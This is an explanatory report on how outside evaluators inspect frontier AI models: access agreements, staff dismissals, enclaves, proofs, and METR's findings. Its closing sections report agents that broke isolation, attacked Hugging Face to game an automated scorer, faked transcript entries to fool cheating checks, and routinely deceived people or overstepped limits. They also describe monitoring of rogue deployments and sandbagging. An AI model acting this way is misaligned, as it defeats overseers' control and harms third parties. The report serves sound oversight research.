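The second restriction, which is closer to a veto, bars Transluce from publishing any results related to internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one of them. These models may be more capable than the ones customers can use, and some may never be released. ITPro has reported that OpenAI won't release its next Astra model because of safety worries. If Transluce found serious deception in a model like that, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

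Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to a body outside OpenAI's management, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal to the committee over access, redactions or other conditions. It would normally start with its contact at OpenAI and then go to executives and the committee, but it can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee could press OpenAI to fix a problem. Transluce doesn't say whether the committee can overrule a redaction, and the published terms don't require the committee to make any finding public.

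Transluce's terms also set no deadline for OpenAI's review of the report. A company that can't veto a report may still make it less useful by taking months to review it, particularly if customers are already using the model it covers. METR's request for timely publication was aimed at this sort of delay.

METR's and Goodfire's rights to publish their work at OpenAI are largely unclear. OpenAI says that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings", which could mean anything from a full account of a training run to a research paper about a new method. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research jointly reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR wanted to share.

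### Talking to employees

Evaluators can rarely learn from documents which other documents exist. An engineer who worked on a training run can tell them that the team abandoned a test because the results were confusing, or that the final report omits an important discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

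Von Arx also complained to NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak with employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

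This arrangement lets OpenAI direct Apollo to the people who know the subject, and an approved employee doesn't have to wonder whether a conversation breaks the rules. But it also makes a confidential warning to Apollo almost impossible. An employee who thinks a manager has misled Apollo would have to let OpenAI know about the conversation before telling Apollo why.

A second rule limits what Apollo can do with the answers. It may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation or Apollo can establish the fact independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo has three options:

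1. It can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and, if it finds one, publish the fact on that basis.
2. It can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off, then cite the attestation.
3. If the logs are unavailable and OpenAI declines to attest, it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from publication of a rumour or an honest mistake, and a careful evaluator would want to corroborate the engineer's story anyway. But Apollo has given up the ability, which an evaluator would ordinarily have, to report an uncorroborated statement and label it as one. Asking for the attestation may also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the monitor.

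According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff message each other. She thought this fit poorly with the idea of giving an evaluator an employee's access. Slack contains customer information, personal remarks and product plans, so a company has fair reasons not to open all of it. But it may also contain the first report of a strange result, written before anyone considered how it would look to an outsider. As a compromise, a company could open only the channels where staff discuss the training run or safeguard under review.

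Anthropic is much more permissive about staff contact. It encourages employees to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks, with exceptions for the closed categories. Press accounts don't say whether METR can interview people privately or read Anthropic's internal chat. Employees with permission to speak may still hesitate if a manager can find out what they said.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

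The rules on contact with staff became more important after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said on 1 October that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). All three had been posting publicly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

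The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. According to the article, the events began with the designs that leave less of a model's reasoning in writing. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

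Greenblatt was also one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with them. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for this.

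On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers.

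OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. On 9 October, its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They also said in the statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the company was finalising its contracts with outside assessors. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

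All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies being the source of the leak.

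Wang's case seems less related to evaluators. She says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for good legal reasons. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about a stolen phone. They make it harder for either side to prove whether the researchers shared secrets. Much depends on whether OpenAI had authorised the particular conversations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say in the letter that they dealt with outsiders in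 coordination with board members and senior executives. OpenAI's statements don't address that claim in detail.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to third parties. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argued that a company can dispel such fears only with credible signals, such as actions that require some sacrifice, because it would claim to support open discussion whether or not it did. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of giving vague explanations and expecting people to forget.

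The letter's recommendations were fairly modest. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, maintain open dialogue between its safety staff and the wider field, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement partly meets the request for clear rules. People on the list know that they may talk to Apollo, and everyone else knows that OpenAI must be involved first. The list does much less for open dialogue, because an employee who is not on it may not raise an unwelcome concern privately with Apollo.

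### Employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman responded to a similar pledge from Anthropic by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. By late November, OpenAI had not delivered this, at least to Transluce, which wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so its statement is more persuasive than the same complaint from a rival or a campaigner.

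OpenAI described the access more cautiously than Altman did. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation required. An employee can usually message a colleague without prior approval and can follow a problem into a neighbouring project, while OpenAI's assessors have to ask first. Employees don't have unlimited access either, and a new engineer at a large company may be unable to open most of its code.

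Thezvi praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as part of its White House Accord obligations, without mentioning the September pledge. He suspected the company was backing away from its stronger promise. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms can be justified, since someone studying a model's internals needs different material from someone reviewing test transcripts. But they become a problem when outsiders can't see the differences, and Goodfire's terms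 are too vague for a useful comparison.

Anthropic comes closer to matching the phrase. It gives its METR team roughly the permissions of an internal risk team and a general invitation to ask questions. But Anthropic announced this access for METR alone, and its other evaluators have much less. METR's November report shows that METR saw evidence very few outsiders had ever seen, but could not publish most of what it found most useful.

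### Apollo's principles and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators' own expectations are more specific than Altman's pledge. Apollo holds that a truly independent evaluation requires access equal to an employee's, including all useful data, logs and documents, even when the developer might want to hide something unfavourable. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* contrasts this with the pilot, in which OpenAI provides only the information needed to assess subversion.

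John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has explained why training data and test logs matter. If a developer reports that its model never resists being shut down, the model may generally accept human control, or the developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test. An evaluator can tell which only from the training records. Apollo should be able to make this sort of check for the four claims in its agreement, but it has no general right to do so for other claims.

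The pilot does meet another of Apollo's conditions, one that Apollo considers essential. OpenAI allows Apollo to explain publicly what terms it worked under and where they limited its conclusions. Apollo has called the agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Apollo wants a second contract, so it has a reason to praise the first, but by calling it a first step it also concedes that the agreement falls short.

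METR's October proposal set a similar target for its own field. Under the proposal, outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models would ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and simulation tools. OpenAI's promise to give assessors source code "based on what each evaluation needs" could cover this. The published description of METR's assessment mentions checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, but not training code specifically.

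Transluce has promised to document the pilot's conditions in its final report using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, but it doesn't claim that those conditions meet the standard. Readers can already find out who pays for what in Transluce's pilot, who approves its staff, what it may publish and where it can appeal. Almost none of this information is available for Goodfire. If OpenAI required every assessor to publish an AEF-1 disclosure at the start of the work, readers could learn what the assessor had agreed to without waiting for the final report.

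### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI still defends itself mainly by pointing to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation and promising to deepen the work and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

It is reasonable to start with limited access. A company that gave dozens of newcomers broad access to its systems in the first month might have a serious leak, which would give other companies an excuse to refuse. Investigating a narrow question can also be more useful than a general review. The absence of standards is a weaker excuse for limiting access, since METR and Apollo had both described the access they wanted, and Altman had made his promise without waiting for a standard.

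There is some evidence that OpenAI means to widen access. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper embedded access, though they have not settled the details. By then, Transluce should have a record of every request it made during the pilot and OpenAI's response to each. Negotiations over the next agreement could usefully start with the requests OpenAI declined.

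## Technical means of checking a model without handing it over

A company can use an agreement to penalize an evaluator who leaks a secret, but it can't take the secret back. It can instead arrange the work so that the evaluator never holds the secret. Companies and researchers have four main ways to do this: an interface that runs the evaluator's requests on the company's servers, a controlled room or laptop, a sealed computer that neither side can look into, and a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Evaluators of the leading models already use the first two.

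### Working through an interface

Structured access lets outsiders run chosen operations on a model through a controlled interface while the company keeps the weights. Charnock and colleagues credit the idea to Shevlane in 2022 and to Bucknall and Trager in 2023, among others. A chat window is the simplest version, but an interface can accept much more than prompts.

To fine-tune the model in the biology example, the evaluator uploads a separate set of questions with correct answers. The company's servers train a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator then puts the original hundred questions to that copy. To study activations, the evaluator sends a prompt and names a layer. The server can return the activations, or run the evaluator's probe on them and return only the score. Returning only the score protects the company better, because someone with enough activations might be able to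 reconstruct part of the model.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research has already fine-tuned unreleased checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo could not have made this comparison with the public product, which offers neither checkpoint.

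An interface can reveal more than its designers intended. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's hidden dimension, *h*, which is the length of the list of numbers passed between layers. The method is ordinary linear algebra. In its last step, a language model typically multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of *V* possible next pieces of text. However many prompts the evaluator sends, the lists of *V* scores can vary in at most *h* independent directions. If *V* is 100,000 and *h* is 8,000, an evaluator who collects 10,000 complete lists and counts the independent directions will find about 8,000, which reveals a hidden dimension the company considers secret.

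Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that contracts could deal with this risk. They also raise the more speculative possibility of software that detects the systematic queries such an attack needs. The risk does not seem a good reason to withhold log-probabilities from a trusted evaluator, given how much log-probabilities improve the statistics.

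Because the company controls the server, evaluators who ask for the release version can't tell from the interface alone whether they are getting it. Bucknall and colleagues propose that companies give each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators compare results without learning anything about the model's design. This would be useful and take little effort, but evaluators would still have to trust the company to attach the right identifier.

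### Rooms and company laptops

An interface works well when evaluators know which operation to ask for, but it is much less useful for incident reports that somebody has to read. For these, a company can set up a room where evaluators read documents on its machines and leave with only their notes, perhaps after a check. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. They also list digital controls, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what the evaluator's role requires. METR's team at Anthropic works under a looser version of this arrangement, with company laptops and desks in the ordinary offices.

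A company can also limit how fast data leaves its machines. MINT Research reports that Apollo recommends this for training-run assessments, in which evaluators need raw chains of thought in bulk. The limit has to be set according to what it protects. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and the cap is 1 gigabyte a day. A thief would need almost three years to copy the weights. But a gigabyte of plain text is more than 100 million words, so the same cap would do almost nothing to protect chains of thought.

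There is no cap on what evaluators remember, and working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices could not query the main model involved.

Rooms are also slow and expensive to run for large numbers of people. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) concludes that routine scrutiny will require scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucratic procedures.

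### Why the test questions must stay secret

Whether the evaluator uses an interface or a company laptop, the company can see what the evaluator does, including the test questions. If the company keeps the questions, it can train its next model on them. This could happen by accident if engineers add old usage logs to a training set without noticing that they contain a test. The next model might then score well on the hundred biology questions only because it remembered them.

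*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions commonly leak to models. It reports that a study of 31 models found strong signs of leaked questions in roughly half of them, and that another study found the resulting score inflation grows with model size.

Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to define the conflict between a model's owner, *M*, and an evaluator, *E*. *P*<sub>M</sub> is the information the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information the evaluator wants to keep private (*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅).

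In the biology test, the model's activations fall into the first overlap. The test questions fall into the second, though less obviously. The company needs assurance that the evaluator is running the agreed test and isn't, for example, collecting recipes for toxins. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator, which reveals the questions. But the company doesn't need the questions themselves, so a method that assured it without revealing them would remove half of the conflict.

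Bucknall and colleagues compare an AI company that knows how it will be tested to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the American emissions test from inputs such as speed, steering-wheel position and air pressure. The cars' emission controls worked properly only during the test. An AI company wouldn't need to build in a way of detecting the test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout. Knowing the scoring method can be enough to get a misleadingly good result. If a company learns that an evaluator will count only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, it can make the filter block nearly every request.

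Some test questions also contain dangerous information. For example, a government test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain secrets that the company should not see.

Some companies offer certain customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test kept two secret sets of questions because they were worried about leaks. They ran OpenAI's o3 on the "semi-private" set, which they accepted might leak through commercial interfaces, and held back the fully private one.

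There is a reasonable case for letting the company see the test. After an early evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead help by giving evaluators more access and information, though evaluators would then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew. As a compromise, the two sides could develop the test together on sample questions, while the evaluators keep the questions used in the final test secret.

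The simplest way to protect both sides is to use a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it is entitled to know. NIST, the American standards agency, is launching a similar system, a closed environment that tests models on data their developers have not seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outsiders can submit datasets or models. The first tasks, for models that handle images and text, cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test for deception or weapons. Using an intermediary would also require a company to give up some control to a third party, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult.

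### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave replaces the intermediary with hardware. It is a protected mode in which a computer chip encrypts everything held in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign reports about the software it is running. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

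The signed report contains a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Engineers call the report an attestation, though a chip signs it rather than a company. Users can compare the hash with that of the software they have inspected to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed to. They also supply a fresh random number for the chip to include, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.

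Trask and colleagues describe how a company and an evaluator can use an enclave for a test:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides check the signed report.
3. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and any scoring code. Everything travels encrypted.
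4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

The fourth step is awkward because the company's code reveals the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. A program checks the blacked-out code against the list, so the evaluator can approve code without reading all of it, knowing that the hidden parts cannot send the questions to the company.

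OpenMined, a non-profit that builds the software for managing these steps, first tried the approach with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The evaluator could see the architecture, and neither side risked exposing a real secret.

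The second attempt, in summer 2026, involved real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit run by Miles Brundage, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. MLCommons, an industry group that maintains safety tests, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from a reserve set that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

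Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test. According to MINT Research, AVERI sent Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The pilot demonstrated the method, but the public therefore learned nothing new about whether the model was safe.

Google hasn't published the model's size, but the test used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If each weight took up two bytes and the whole model had to fit in that memory, it had at most about 40 billion weights. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing past trillions of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights would need 25 such processors just to hold them.

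NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that its newer hardware can protect up to eight processors working together. An evaluation that uses more than eight needs a protected cluster, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model.

Trask and colleagues say the protection slows computation by less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's measurements, not from the pilot. NVIDIA now claims up to 98% of normal speed. Neither pilot's report gives a financial cost, but the 2024 pilot recorded the time. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. For the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues again identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

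Three Google DeepMind researchers write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator’s test prompts". The technical report, which all three co-wrote, supports a weaker claim. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components proved too difficult, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or have it checked against the list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched its published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

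These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test in this pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. There is no evidence that Google read the questions, and doing so would have been much harder than reading the log of an ordinary interface. But an evaluator who doesn't want to rely on Google would do better to use another provider's machines.

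That would require Google to send its weights elsewhere, which companies are reluctant to do. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a possible solution from OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protection. Under its standard, the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves it meets conditions set by the model's developer. The standard is still a developer preview, and its public tests check the logic on made-up data without verifying a real graphics processor.

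An attacker who extracts the secret key from an enclave's chip can forge signatures that look exactly like genuine ones, and better code can't fix this weakness. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. Extracting a key is easiest for whoever has the machine, which is another reason not to let the company under test host it.

Enclave technology may improve because companies want it for their customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a service that uses enclaves to hide customers' prompts from the provider. Miller also reports that the marketplace OpenRouter apparently disconnected three providers, one of which runs only on enclaves, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see who would use them. One case proves little about the hardware, but a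 provider can use good chips and still be careless with the software around them.

Even a perfect enclave would leave some ways to cheat. A company could submit 20 versions of a model and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues note that one developer did something similar on a public leaderboard with 27 private versions. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance on how many runs to allow and publish the results of every run.

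### Proofs that a stated answer came from a stated model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Here, the statement is that a particular secret set of weights produced a particular answer. The evaluator has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider.

A test would run as follows:

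1. The company combines its weights *W* with a random number *r* to produce a short string, *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*), and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from *C*, and the company can't later find different weights that match it.
2. The evaluator sends a test question, *x*.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answer *y* with a proof. The proof establishes that the company knows some *W* and *r* that produce *C*, and that the model with weights *W* gives the answer *y* to *x*.
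4. The evaluator feeds *C*, *x*, *y* and the proof into a checking program, which accepts or rejects them. The evaluator never sees *W*.

The check can be much quicker than running the model again. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and there is a well-known shortcut for checking a multiplication. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *D*, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *v*, and test whether *A*(*Bv*) equals *Dv*, which takes only 3 million. If *D* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided the checker picks the numbers in *v* from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge proofs use related random checks on values that the company has committed to and kept hidden.

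The company does most of the computation. Besides running the model, it has to commit to a vast number of intermediate results and prove that each follows from the earlier ones. It usually also has to convert the model's fractional numbers to whole numbers, so the evaluator may be testing a slightly rounded copy.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss two 2024 proposals for using zero-knowledge proofs in audits but give no proving times or model sizes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably both need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before companies could use them reliably at scale.

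Slow proofs could make an evaluation take months. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers a question in 10 seconds and proving the answer takes 1,000 times as long, or about 2.8 hours. Proving the answers to 1,000 questions would then occupy one machine for about 116 days.

The evaluator could save most of that time with spot checks. After the company had returned all 1,000 answers, the evaluator would pick 60 at random for proof. Proving those 60 would take about a week. If the company had faked a fraction *f* of its answers, the chance of catching at least one fake in *k* checks is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 95% with 5% faked and 60 checks. But if the company had faked a single crucial answer, the chance would be only 6%, so the evaluator should also demand proofs for the answers that matter most.

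This would be a strong defence against the trick Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a developer returns the model's answer to a different question, because the developer could not produce a valid proof for the switched answer.

The proof does not establish that customers use the committed model. A company could commit to a cautious version, pass the test and sell a different one. To rule this out, it would also have to prove that the answers it gives ordinary customers come from the committed model. Bucknall and colleagues think such cryptographic guarantees may be possible in the longer term. Even then, the safety filters and standing instructions around the model could differ from those used in the test, unless the proof covered them as well.

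A proof also can't show whether a model's wrong answers are deliberate. The method catches a company that lies about its model's output, but if the model recognises the biology test and answers badly to hide its abilities, the company can truthfully prove that the committed weights produced those answers.

In the procedure above, the company reads the questions. Bucknall and colleagues criticise both 2024 proposals for assuming that the model's owner can see the whole audit. They knew of no work that would give evaluators a cryptographic guarantee that a company's interface isn't logging their questions. An enclave is currently the better tool for keeping the questions from the company.

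### What evaluators can use now

| Means | Who can read the test questions | What the evaluator has to trust | Use on closed models by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The company | The company's word about which model answered | Routine for prompts, less common for fine-tuning |
| Rooms and company devices | The company, if the test runs on its machines | That the company has provided the relevant files | In use, for example by METR at Anthropic |
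| Secure enclave | Only the evaluator, if the protection holds | The chip manufacturer, the cloud provider and any code nobody could inspect | Two tests of one small Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company | The mathematics and the software | Research proposals |

Enclaves are closer to practical use than the table might suggest. AVERI tested a commercial product, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though Google introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been on general sale for a year by then. Much of the remaining work is organisational, such as writing standard contracts and code that reviewers can approve once and reuse. NIST has begun working with OpenMined to inform voluntary standards, which could reduce the negotiation before each test. A sensible next step would be to test a current flagship model on a machine that its developer doesn't operate.

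Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. They may first become worthwhile for small components, such as safety filters. A company could prove that the filter it had committed to blocked a given request, without having to prove anything about the much larger model behind it.

Enclaves and proofs work best for questions that an evaluator can write down in advance, but much of an investigation depends on questions that arise along the way. For example, an evaluator reads a strange transcript, wonders whether it is connected to a change in training, and asks an engineer. In an enclave, both sides must approve new code for every new idea, and the evaluator may have to reveal their suspicion when explaining the code. Neither method can help an evaluator discover a training run that the company never mentioned.

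Interviews and open-ended reading are still necessary, despite the problems of trust they bring. Technical methods can then do some of the checking. If an engineer says that an earlier checkpoint did much better on biology, the evaluator can ask the company to load that checkpoint into an enclave and run a hundred questions on it, without revealing the questions to the company.

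## What reviewers with inside access have found

### Four companies in early 2026

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public details could appear in the public report.

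METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents could take harmful actions (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the safeguards would fail to stop them (opportunity). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

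METR qualified the worrying part of this conclusion with "plausibly" and stated the reassuring part more firmly. It said its broad analysis and deep access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Any competent outsider could have obtained some of the evidence. Agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Inside access helped more with this last finding, because companies had privately told METR about incidents they had not published.

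Inside access probably mattered most for a finding about how the models were built. METR learned that none of the four companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look readable. Together, these facts suggested that a company could catch a scheming agent by reading its chain of thought. A tester with only a chat window can see that a model writes out its reasoning, but can't tell whether it could have done the same work without writing it out.

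That finding covers only the models of February and March, so it can't settle the later dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra model reveals less of its thinking.

The companies could not veto the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public detail about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

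Any participant could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR's summary mentions no changes the companies made as a result of the exercise. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a difficult test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised several large joint projects. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

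METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. They visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in all. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

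The transcripts helped explain why the agents attacked. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and METR thought the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

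The agents also expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they extensively researched how to alter the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were trying to fool.

Hugging Face could work out from its own logs what the intruding agents had done and when, but the logs were unlikely to contain the agents' reasons, which affect the remedy. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding those answers better. But impossible tasks seem to have led the agents to look for ways to cheat, so OpenAI would also need to remove those tasks and deal with the agents' willingness to cheat. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. At least one described the activity as malicious in its chain of thought and then refused to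 take part.

The investigators' understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the attack. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, chosen by a simple search for use of the main message board. They learned only then that a recurring word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent, usually one that was directing much of the work.

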